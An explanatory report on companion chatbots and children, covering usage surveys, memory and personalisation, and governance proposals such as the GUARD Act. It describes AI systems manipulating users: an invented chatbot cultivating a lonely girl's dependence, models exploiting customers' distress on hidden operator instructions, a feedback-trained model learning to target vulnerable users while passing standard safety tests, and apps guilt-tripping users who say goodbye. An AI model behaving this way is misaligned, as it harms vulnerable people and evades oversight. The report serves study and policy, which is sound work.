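# AI agents that form lasting relationships with children and exploit their vulnerabilities: how they work and how they might be governed

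## Chatbots that keep up a relationship, and how children use them

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that can meet social needs and keep up a relationship over many sessions, whether or not the company sells it for that purpose. This definition includes both ChatGPT and apps that offer a girlfriend with a name and a face. Most children in the United States and Australia have used a chatbot of some kind. Some of these systems record what a child tells them, adapt to it, and message the child unprompted. The worry is that such a system can detect a child's vulnerabilities and exploit them for months, even if nobody planned it and no single message looks wrong.

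In an invented case, a twelve-year-old girl who has just changed schools uses a chatbot called Rowan to practise French. In the first week she mentions that she eats lunch alone, and Rowan replies that this sounds hard and that she was right to say so. In the second week Rowan starts the session by asking, "How was lunch today?" In the third she complains about her mother, and Rowan replies that she can always talk it through in the chat if that is easier. In the fourth she stays away for two days, and Rowan messages her at half past nine in the evening, "I was thinking about you! How did the French test go?" In the fifth a classmate invites her to a birthday party. She is nervous, and Rowan tells her that she doesn't have to go if it doesn't feel right, and that they could carry on with their story. In the sixth she writes that nobody gets her the way Rowan does, and Rowan replies, "I'm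 always here for you."

Any one of these messages could have come from a kind aunt, and a filter that checks messages one at a time for sex, violence or self-harm would not flag them. The pattern shows only when they are read in order. The girl's loneliness comes up in week one, and later messages return to it as an opening line, a reason to confide in Rowan rather than her mother, and an excuse to miss the party. By the end she talks to the chatbot every night.

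Adults who review such conversations look for different warning signs. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed parents and experts in developmental psychology real conversations that young people had had on Character.AI, a popular companion app. Parents tended to worry about single events, such as a mention of suicide or some flirting, while the experts paid more attention to frequency and duration. The study was small (eight parents and 13 experts in the main round), and participants saw mainly snippets, which made it hard to judge patterns over time. Still, it suggests that many parents could read the girl's six weeks of messages one by one and see no cause for concern.

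A vulnerability is a trait or circumstance that makes a person easier to influence against their interests, such as grief, being young or the girl's loneliness. Exploitation means using a person's vulnerability to change their behaviour in a way that harms them, whether or not anyone intended it. A chatbot can therefore exploit a lonely child even if nobody at the company decided that she should miss a party. If she comes to rely on the chatbot for comfort or self-worth, in a way that is hard to give up and crowds out other help, that is emotional dependence. The reply about the party is also a mild case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when this is untruthful or bad for the user. A minor is anyone under 18 unless a particular law sets another age. The operator is the company that makes the chatbot available to users, and it bears most of the legal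 duties.

Proposals for governing these systems use three more terms. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range, from estimation to identity documents. A design duty is a legal requirement on how a product works or behaves, such as a ban on late-night messages to children, rather than a rule about one item of content. A duty of care is an open-ended obligation to take reasonable steps to protect users from foreseeable harm. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) argues for a duty of care for companion chatbots, on the grounds that rules against listed risks miss the power a company gains by controlling an intimate relationship.

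### The parts of a persistent agent

A persistent agent is a conversational AI system that carries information about a user from one session to the next and may start contact itself. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. On its own, the model has no fixed character and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. According to Fraser and colleagues, developers retrain the model or write standing instructions for it so that the same persona appears every time, with its own name and temperament and often an avatar or a voice. Persistent memory uses earlier conversations to shape later ones, so a French test mentioned one week can come up again in another. Personalisation uses that memory to fit topics and tone to the user. Many products also send messages without waiting for the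 user to write first.

Such systems, often called autonomous, are only partly so, because they have a good deal of latitude in how they pursue goals but very little in choosing them. The model generates the replies, and no employee approves them. In products that send unprompted messages, software may also determine when to send them, for example after two days of silence. But the operator decides whether the product sends such messages at all, writes the persona, sets what the memory may hold and chooses the measure of success, which could be how accurately the user handles French verbs or how many minutes they spend in the app.

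### Four places where children meet them

Companion apps are the most visible kind. Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and Chai offer friendship, emotional support or romance. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, counted more than 100 AI companions by early 2025. Some official definitions cover only these apps. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, defines AI companions as chatbots designed for personalised, emotionally engaging interaction and treats generic chatbots separately.

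That leaves out the general assistants that most of the children use, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. These present themselves as tools, yet children confide in them too. Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to machines*, surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 for eSafety. Half of those who had used an assistant had used one for something personal or social, such as advice on a situation or a chat about feelings. Among children who had used a companion app, the share was slightly lower, at 45%. The researchers suspect that some children did not want to admit to such use, or that the questions missed some uses. Assistant users more often sought personal advice (46% against 28%), while companion users more often wanted company, role play or flirtation (43% against 28%), though the companion figures come from fewer than a hundred users. Fraser and colleagues also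 note that people often start with a practical purpose and only later become involved in the relationship, as the girl with the French verbs did.

Social media and games also have AI characters. Children can talk to Snapchat's My AI and to Meta AI in the same apps they use to talk to friends, without installing anything else. Herbert and colleagues class both as assistants, and about a quarter of the children who had used either reported a personal use. A game character that runs on a language model can have all the same parts, but the main surveys do not count such characters separately.

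Talking toys let a child talk to an AI model through a speaker in a soft or plastic body, so children can use them before learning to read. Yu and colleagues mention toys as one way AI companions already reach children. The number of children who own one is hard to estimate, because the large surveys begin at age nine or later and so miss the most likely owners. The Australian survey also left out home voice assistants such as Alexa.

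### How many children, and for what

Surveys roughly agree on how many children use chatbots in general. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used them in autumn 2025. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reported 67% for ages 9 to 17 in March 2026. Its publisher, Common Sense Media, is an advocacy group that recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. In Australia, eSafety reported in March 2026 that 79% of children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI assistant or companion.

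The newest American figures come from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17, reported in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Use rises from 36% among nine-year-olds to 73% at thirteen, the official minimum age for the most popular chatbots.

The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, announced in July that four in five of the 5,500 students it surveyed had used some type of AI. In October, NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) put chatbot use at 90%, apparently among the same students. Anyone who has used a chatbot has used AI, so the two figures must have been counted differently, or one of them is wrong.

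Estimates of how many children use chatbots for companionship, however, differ widely. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media survey, found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, which is the figure legislators and journalists know best. The Australian figure is 8%.

| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teens aged 13–17, April–May 2025 | Ever used an "AI companion", including ChatGPT used as one | 72% |
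| Same survey | Same | Use for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teens aged 13–17, September–October 2025 | Ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| Herbert and colleagues | 1,950 Australian children aged 10–17, February–March 2026 | Ever used a product marketed as a companion | 8% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children aged 9–17, March 2026 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users |
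| Same survey | Same | Would take feelings or problems to a chatbot first | 5% |
| The Jed Foundation | Over 5,500 US students in its partner schools, October 2025–April 2026 | Talk to AI for companionship | More than 10% |

Most of the gap between 72% and 8% comes from how the two studies defined companions. Robb and Mann told respondents that companions are "like digital friends or characters", gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, and added that ChatGPT or Claude could count if a person used them that way. Herbert and colleagues classified products by their marketing, so they counted a child who confided in ChatGPT every night as an assistant user. Age explains little of the gap, since the figure for Australian teenagers alone is only 10%. Robb wondered, in comments to Education Week (2025), whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models behind them. His data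 give this some support, since 46% of the sample said they viewed or used companions as a tool or program.

The two surveys are easier to compare on what children use chatbots for than on which products they use. In Robb and Mann's sample, 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support. In the Pew sample, a few months later and with different wording, 12% had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. The 12% figure deserves more weight than the 72% because two surveys of the same age group in the same country produced it.

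"Ever used" also counts many children who were only curious. Robb and Mann's figure falls from 72% for any use to 52% for use at least a few times a month and 13% for daily use. Common Sense Media's 37% is a share of children who use AI, equivalent to about 32% of all children surveyed. A question's wording can also raise the figure. According to Futurism, 19% of American high school students told the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, that they *or a friend* had used AI to have a romantic relationship. If one student has done so and four friends know about it, all five can answer yes. Robb and Mann asked teenagers about themselves, and 8% reported romantic or flirtatious use.

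The Australian figure of 8% may be too low, however, because the researchers recruited children through their parents, from a panel of volunteers, and children may hide this kind of use. Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion app knew about it, compared with 85% for assistants. Use is also probably growing. The Independent's *1 in 5 American adolescents have gone to an AI chatbot* (2026) reports a survey by the research institute RAND, in which the share of 12- to 21-year-olds seeking mental health advice from chatbots rose within a year from one in eight to one in five, though that group includes young adults.

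Most children still use chatbots mainly for homework and amusement. In Robb and Mann's survey, 80% of companion users spent more time with friends than with the AI, and in the newest Common Sense Media survey, only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed AI "a lot". A minority of children form the relationships discussed here, and vulnerable children are overrepresented among them. Of Australian children with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17% had used a companion app, compared with 7% of children without a disability. In the March 2026 American survey, 45% of the AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of the rest. A quarter of all the children who had discussed these things with AI said they sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. Surveys like these don't show whether the loneliness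 or the chatbot use came first.

### What changes between early childhood and late adolescence

These surveys cover children at very different stages of development. Preschool children readily treat a toy or a puppet as if it had feelings. From about four they prefer to learn from someone who has been right before, but they have little idea why anyone might want to persuade them of something. Children mostly learn later in childhood that a friendly voice may serve a seller's interest, and even then they don't always apply that understanding in the moment. Attachment, which psychologists define as a bond with particular people to whom a child turns for comfort when frightened or upset, also changes with age. Small children turn to parents and other carers, while adolescents turn increasingly to friends and later to romantic partners. Sensitivity to acceptance and rejection rises around puberty,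 while self-control continues to mature into the twenties. So a sixteen-year-old can know that a chatbot is software and still want its approval. Much of this research is older than today's chatbots, so applying it to them is an inference, though a reasonable one.

Usage surveys partly support this. Robb and Mann found that 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted advice from AI companions quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. In Australia, the youngest users, aged 10 to 12, were the most likely to "hang out" with a chatbot or chat about their interests (21%, compared with 15% of teenagers), but 16- and 17-year-olds more often asked one for advice about their mental health (24% compared with 16%).

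## How an agent comes to know and use a child's weak points

A chatbot learns about a child mainly through text. In each session, the child writes something, the model infers more than the child wrote, and a memory system saves part of this and feeds it back to the model later. The model adjusts its replies accordingly, and the child's reactions can become training data for its next version. This process can lead to exploitation that nobody planned, because the model may score higher in training when it exploits a few users.

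### From a remark about lunch to a stored note

Companion chatbots get users to disclose personal information largely by asking for it. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions ended nearly every message with a question. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down, and then that its words had helped. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked him to describe how he was feeling now.

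People answer such questions partly because the replies read as if a person had written them. In their literature review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They argue that knowing the other party is software may not be enough to stop it.

The model can also infer things the child never said. If a girl writes that she ate lunch in the library again, a language model will readily continue the conversation as if she had said she was lonely. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American college students, about 90 queries each, and had two models guess the students' political views from it. The students rated the guesses as at least somewhat accurate in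 71% of cases for one model and 45% for the other. They did not test for loneliness or grief, but a chatbot that a child confides in has more evidence of those than a homework assistant has of a student's politics.

The software has to save details about a child to use them in later conversations. In ChatGPT, the model can call a tool that writes a short note about the user, and the system adds the saved notes to the text the model receives with each new message. Other products search old conversations instead. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a research platform modelled on Character.AI. It keeps a lasting record for each character, and it also searches for relevant earlier passages and adds them to the prompt.

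*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 such notes from the ChatGPT histories of 80 adults, who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 4% of the notes followed a recognisable request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT had saved the rest without one. Just over half contained psychological information, such as one user's fear of failure in career decisions, though this category is broad and could include a note that someone wants to learn French. OpenAI's stated policy is not to save sensitive information unless the user asks, yet 35% of the participants had health information in their notes. These shares are rough because another model labelled the notes, and it agreed with human reviewers only about three-quarters of the time on the legal categories.

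Most of the notes were accurate, which is part of the difficulty. An entry such as "Eats lunch alone since changing schools" would be true and harmless for the girl who practises French with Rowan, and a kind teacher would remember the same thing. Users may even take being remembered as a sign of affection. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said she felt her companion cared because he would suddenly bring up a small detail from days before.

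### What the notes do to the replies

A stored profile tends to make a model more agreeable. Jain and colleagues had five models give advice on personal conflicts, with and without the students' data, and used another model to check whether each reply told the user they had done anything wrong. The memory profile raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout, though the raw conversations did, and neither significantly changed GPT-5.1.

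Agreement is sometimes right. A girl who says it hurts to eat alone deserves to hear that it does. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model should have corrected or questioned the user. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. So some of the effect comes from having a personal, sociable context, whoever the user is. Memory also allows another kind of flattery, in which the chatbot confirms memories it does not have. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, includes this as a separate category. If the girl writes "you know how my mum always shouts at me", Rowan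 may agree even though she has never mentioned it.

Sycophancy alone does not amount to exploitation. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models will exploit a customer's weak point when an operator gives them a reason to. They had 15 models act as customer-service assistants in 540 invented scenarios, and secretly instructed each model to steer the customer towards the option it would not otherwise have recommended. An airline assistant, for instance, had to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. When the customer said money was tight, the assistant gave that as the reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the models followed such instructions, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. In the nine open models, a customer who mentioned anxiety received an exploitative reply 6.7 percentage points more often than a calm one,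 after allowing for how the models behaved without the instruction. For money worries the difference was 10.4 points.

Having nobody to talk to made no difference to how often the models exploited a customer. This offers little reassurance about lonely children, because none of the scenarios asked the models to prolong a conversation, and loneliness is much more useful for that than for promoting a flight voucher. When the models did use a customer's isolation, they most often offered themselves as someone to rely on, much as Rowan does when the girl complains about her mother. The researchers gave the models their goals and looked at single replies to invented customers, so the experiment shows what models can do with a disclosure but not how they would come to do it unasked. Not all models go along. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies, and GPT-5.4-mini exploited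 customers with money worries less than it exploited the others.

### One relationship and millions of users

The model itself does not change during a relationship. Every user of the same version uses the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, and only the text in the prompt differs. If someone deleted the notes about the girl, Rowan would not recognize her.

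Training changes the weights, and so affects every user, including children whose memory feature is off. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores many replies and adjusts the weights so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. What the model learns therefore depends on where the scores come from, which may be paid raters, other models, or users who click a thumbs-up or simply keep chatting. Developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, according to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a paper on how users can corrupt that feedback. Some developers have optimised directly for engagement. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users.

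Training and memory reinforce each other. Training can teach the model to offer company whenever a user seems lonely, but it is unlikely to teach the model that one particular girl eats alone. The model gets details like that from memory, and can use them to identify which users are lonely.

### Why it pays to exploit only a few

Even without offenders who set up an agent to prey on children, ordinary commercial training could produce exploitation as a by-product. In an example with invented numbers, a companion app has 100 users, and its operator trains the model to maximise a reward, such as hours of use per day. A user whom the model treats normally yields a reward of 1. The model can also "cultivate" a user's weak point, as Rowan did with the girl's loneliness. Two of the 100 would then become dependent and yield 5 each, while the other 98 would find it cloying and yield only 0.5 each.

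| What the model does | Total reward | Average per user |
|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone normally | 100 × 1 = 100 | 1.00 |
| Cultivates everyone | 2 × 5 + 98 × 0.5 = 59 | 0.59 |
| Cultivates only the susceptible two | 2 × 5 + 98 × 1 = 108 | 1.08 |

A model that cannot distinguish between its users does best by treating them all normally, so training would steer it away from exploiting any of them. Training starts to reward exploitation once the model can recognise which users are susceptible.

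The model doesn't have to recognise susceptible users very reliably, either. Cultivating a susceptible user gains 4 and cultivating anyone else loses 0.5, so cultivating a user is worthwhile on average whenever the chance that they are susceptible is better than one in nine. For a user picked at random, the chance is only one in fifty, but a note that a child eats lunch alone might raise it enough. If the model cultivated the two susceptible users and ten others by mistake, the average would still be 1.03.

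This reward does not count the missed birthday party. Training would stop favouring cultivation if each dependent user lowered the score by more than 4, but the operator would have to detect dependence and choose to include it in the score.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was the first to show experimentally that training can have this result. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave it the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated this for several rounds. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. When all of these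 users rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

The researchers then made only some of the users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Background text implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did this when the background text no longer implied that anyone was gullible, so it could use other cues.

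The ordinary safeguards did not work well. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test questions did not look like messages from those users. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but in one, a booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began manipulating users more subtly, by talking them out of their trips. When the researchers had the therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model actually arrives at its answer, but a reader checking it for bad intentions would have found few.

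This is strong evidence that the incentive exists but weaker evidence about Rowan. The users were simulated, the conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and the model had no memory between sessions, so it could not cultivate a user over time. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. They found the same pattern in other small models, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators.

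Later work suggests that most people don't train models to flatter them, at least not strongly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of people's choices between pairs of replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and much of this margin came from cases where agreement was appropriate. However, Williams and colleagues' mechanism needs only a small minority of people who reward flattery, and averages can hide one. On Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the reply they prefer, the margin rose to 23 points when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, and a twelve-year-old's complaints about her mother may well be of that kind. In another of the collections, which sampled raters across five countries, the margin for such cases was slightly negative.

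A company that sets out to build a more supportive chatbot for children could end up with a more flattering one. Many developers now have a model score a chatbot's replies against written criteria during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, among them empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small model with criteria that either stressed or suppressed them. Stressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. This effect was modest and came from hand-picked values in a single model, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

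### Replies to a goodbye

The user's wishes and the operator's interest in engagement conflict most clearly when the user wants to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond at that point. They had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps, exchange four pairs of messages and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two reviewers classified 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps as manipulative in one or more of six ways.

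| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to be hurt or abandoned | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Refusing to let the user go | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
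| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% |

The rate of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and zero on Flourish. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. One app is not much to generalise from, but Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them.

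The audit shows less about what causes the clinging. All the replies came after only four exchanges, on new accounts or in fresh conversations, so the apps had no stored weak point to use, and the clinging was part of their normal behavior. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether it came from training, the developers' instructions or something else. On role-play apps, some characters may cling because the users who created them wrote them that way.

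The tactics work, at least briefly. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral or a manipulative reply. Those who received the neutral reply stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. Those who received a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. The other four tactics tested also kept people longer. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, while enjoyment and guilt did not. In a sample of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and many were polite about it. The effect was as strong after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so it does not depend on a long relationship.

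Customers may not punish it, either. In a further experiment, adults who saw the chatbot beg or refuse to let the user go were more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint about one more thing, which had been the most effective tactic, did not have this effect.

Chen and Hiniker's study describes relationships that last for months. It covers much more than how users leave their companions, and ten of the 16 participants were still with theirs. One woman decided to delete the app after her exams, but the companion's farewell made her second-guess herself. When she logged back in years later for the study, it wrote that it had missed her. Another woman was visiting her boyfriend when her companion sent notifications asking why she was "with a person and not me". A third used up her free messages quarrelling with her companion and had to pay to make peace. In the most extreme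 case, a companion threatened to kill itself when the user wanted to break up. A different user had based that character on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the persona may explain the threat better than engagement training does. The study shows that such things happen, but not how often, because the researchers recruited partly from online forums and the participants chose which chats to share.

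Some people may also feel worse once they stop using a companion. Deng and colleagues had 102 adults use role-play companions for seven days and then go without them for seven. Participants who were depressed, lonely or socially anxious at the start felt better during use, but some of them had worse depressive symptoms after stopping. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the decline may have had other causes. A company that measured success by users' mood right after a chat would have missed the decline.

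### Classifications of harmful traits

Researchers have started to classify these behaviours, but their schemes cover different things. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) groups manipulative outputs by whether they affect the user's beliefs, amount of use or decisions. Rowan's half-past-nine message belongs to the second group and the advice about the party to the third. Chen and Hiniker describe "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. In their interviews, these patterns served to manufacture intimacy, foster co-dependency or override the user's boundaries. Freire and colleagues have a broader list of 21 concerns about treating AI as human, ranging from effects on knowledge and feelings to effects on institutions.

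Knox and colleagues' scheme is the most useful for governance because it includes causes. They list 18 potentially harmful traits of companions and discuss four in detail: the relationship has no natural end, the operator can withdraw the product, the companion acts as if it feared abandonment, and it makes users feel protective. They link each trait to possible causes, such as training data, engagement targets and commercial incentives, and to harms, such as reduced autonomy. They present these links as hypotheses to test, but even untested the links are useful because the same behaviour can need different remedies depending on its cause. If a chatbot begs a child to stay because its training data is full of melodrama, better data or instructions might stop it. If it begs because begging raised its reward in training, the behaviour may return in a subtler form, as it did with the booking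 assistant.

### What carries over from adults to minors

These experiments and interviews included no minors, and the studies by Williams and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues involved no human users. The findings about software should still apply fairly well to children. A memory tool saves notes the same way whether the user is twelve or forty, unless the operator has set different rules for children, and a stored profile should make the model more agreeable in either case.

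The incentive also applies to children, and may well be stronger. In the example above, 2 users in 100 were susceptible. If 12 children in 100 were susceptible, cultivating only those children would yield an average of 1.48 instead of 1.08. Even cultivating every child would yield 1.04, slightly more than treating them all normally. If enough children are susceptible, then, the model would not need any information about the individual child.

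It is harder to say how children would react to these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues name adolescents as a subject for future research. In their experiments, adults turned against an app mainly when they perceived its message as manipulative. Younger children are less likely to notice manipulation, which suggests they are more vulnerable. But some adults kept writing out of politeness, whereas a bored ten-year-old may close the app.

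Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, provide some direct evidence. They died if neglected, and Knox and colleagues cite reports of children who were distressed by these deaths, even though the pets could not hold a conversation. In some versions, a pet that a child had looked after well grew up, found a partner and moved out.

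## The case for keeping children off relationship-forming chatbots

Training can teach a chatbot to exploit lonely users even when nobody intends it, and the usual safeguards often miss this. One response is to keep children away from any chatbot that forms relationships. Supporters of this position include Common Sense Media, the American consumer group Public Citizen, several child-safety organisations, and the sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), a bill that would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18.

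People who want to keep children off these chatbots regard the relationship itself as the hazard. In *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) argues that loneliness normally prompts people to look for company, and that a chatbot that soothes loneliness can remove that prompt. If so, Rowan could harm the girl who practises French with it even if every reply were kind and true, because she might feel well enough to skip the party. Claypool adds that a chatbot can never become the human companion it resembles. Two people who meet online can later meet in person, but a user who grows attached to a chatbot can never do the same with it, and four suicides appear to have involved users who struggled with this.

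Content filters can block harmful messages, but they don't end a child's friendship with a chatbot. Filters may also weaken as conversations get longer. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI. Claypool reports that the company then conceded that its safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions".

Supporters also argue that children cannot consent to a relationship with a chatbot. A twelve-year-old may know that the chatbot is software, but she has little idea what its operator measures or why it messages her when it does. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide after using Character.AI, told a Senate subcommittee that an adult who had sent him the same messages as the chatbot would be in prison. Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation quotes this testimony in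 the Washington Examiner's *AI intimacy is turning abusive. Congress must act*. The comparison is strong for sexual messages, where a child's agreement is no defence. It is weaker for friendship, because children often befriend coaches and older cousins, and whether that harms them depends on what the older person does.

Finally, supporters want sellers to prove that companions are safe before children use them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wrote the GUARD Act with Senator Josh Hawley, told colleagues "I'm done with 'trust us'", according to his office's *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children From AI Chatbots Approved*. He had some reason for distrust, because Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

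Public Citizen's model state law would let minors use a therapy chatbot if independent, peer-reviewed clinical trials had shown that it was safe and effective, and if a licensed professional prescribed it and monitored its use. Neither the model law nor the GUARD Act makes such an exception for ordinary companion chatbots, so a company would have to turn away sixteen-year-olds even if it had proved its companion safe for them.

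Supporters disagree most about general assistants such as ChatGPT. McNamara's Washington Examiner article goes furthest, urging OpenAI, xAI and Meta to restrict minors' open-ended chats as Character.AI has done. Taken literally, that restriction would end most of what teenagers do with ChatGPT, including homework help. Common Sense Media objects to companions, but in its own survey that category could include ChatGPT.

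Public Citizen's model law would bar minors from products that mainly serve as companions, but would let them use other chatbots that lack "human-like features", such as expressing emotions, inviting attachment or nudging the user to come back for company. The law would still allow generic encouragement. Rowan could correct the girl's verbs, and could probably tell her that eating alone sounds hard, but it could not write "I was thinking about you!"

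### Fifty hours on Character.AI

Supporters rely most on a 2025 test by two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative. For ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, adults posed on Character.AI as five invented children aged 12 to 15, including Emma, a 13-year-old with autism and depression who often felt lonely. The researchers picked ten characters to suit each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each character for 15 minutes and mentioned the child's age within the first five. They then dropped 24 of the 50 characters as too passive and returned to the other 26 for conversations of 30 to 60 minutes. In about 50 hours they counted 669 harmful replies, or one every four and a half minutes on average.

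| Category | Harmful replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Telling a child to hide a romantic relationship from their parents |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Claiming to have felt abandoned while the child was away |
| Violence and self-harm | 98 | Suggesting that the child stage a fake kidnapping |
| Mental health risks | 58 | Telling a child to stop taking prescribed medication |
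| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Responding sympathetically to racist ideas |

This is convincing evidence that Character.AI's filters failed. The company had announced new protections for teenagers in December 2024. Its chatbots had sexual conversations with the user even though both the account details and the chat identified the user as a minor. ParentsTogether Action published the transcripts, so readers can check its count.

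The test is a poor guide to how often real children receive such replies. Adults wrote the children's messages and sometimes raised sensitive subjects to see how the character would respond. They kept the characters that asked questions and offered ideas, which may also be the most likely to give harmful replies. The two groups campaign on child safety and decided what counted as harmful, though Jenny Radesky, a developmental paediatrician, helped them with the categories. They tested no other product for comparison.

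The test also supports the exclusion argument less than the total suggests, because a better filter ought to catch most of the 669 replies. The claim that the relationship itself does harm rests mainly on the 173 manipulative replies, and conversations of an hour or less can show little about what happens over months. Some of what the researchers saw does resemble Rowan's behaviour. Many characters messaged the researchers during breaks to ask them to come back. An Eeyore character convinced a "13-year-old" that the only two guests at her birthday party had come to mock her. All the adult researchers felt some compulsion to keep talking longer than they had intended.

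### What the GUARD Act would prohibit

Hawley, Blumenthal and 18 other senators from both parties introduced the bill in October 2025. The first version required age checks for nearly every chatbot. The Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote it, and the version that reached the full Senate in May 2026 requires the checks only for companion chatbots.

The new U.S. Senate text defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a "sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user in one of two ways. One is to persistently show affection or engage with the user's emotional disclosures. The other is to have a lasting persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. The text would bar companies from letting minors use such a chatbot, even with a parent's permission.

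On the day the bill took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account and unlock it only after verifying that the user was an adult. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. Users could show government identification or use age information from a bank, phone or app-store account that was based on identification. Companies could also use any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether someone is an adult. They would have to repeat the check periodically, collect as little data as possible and share none of it with other entities.

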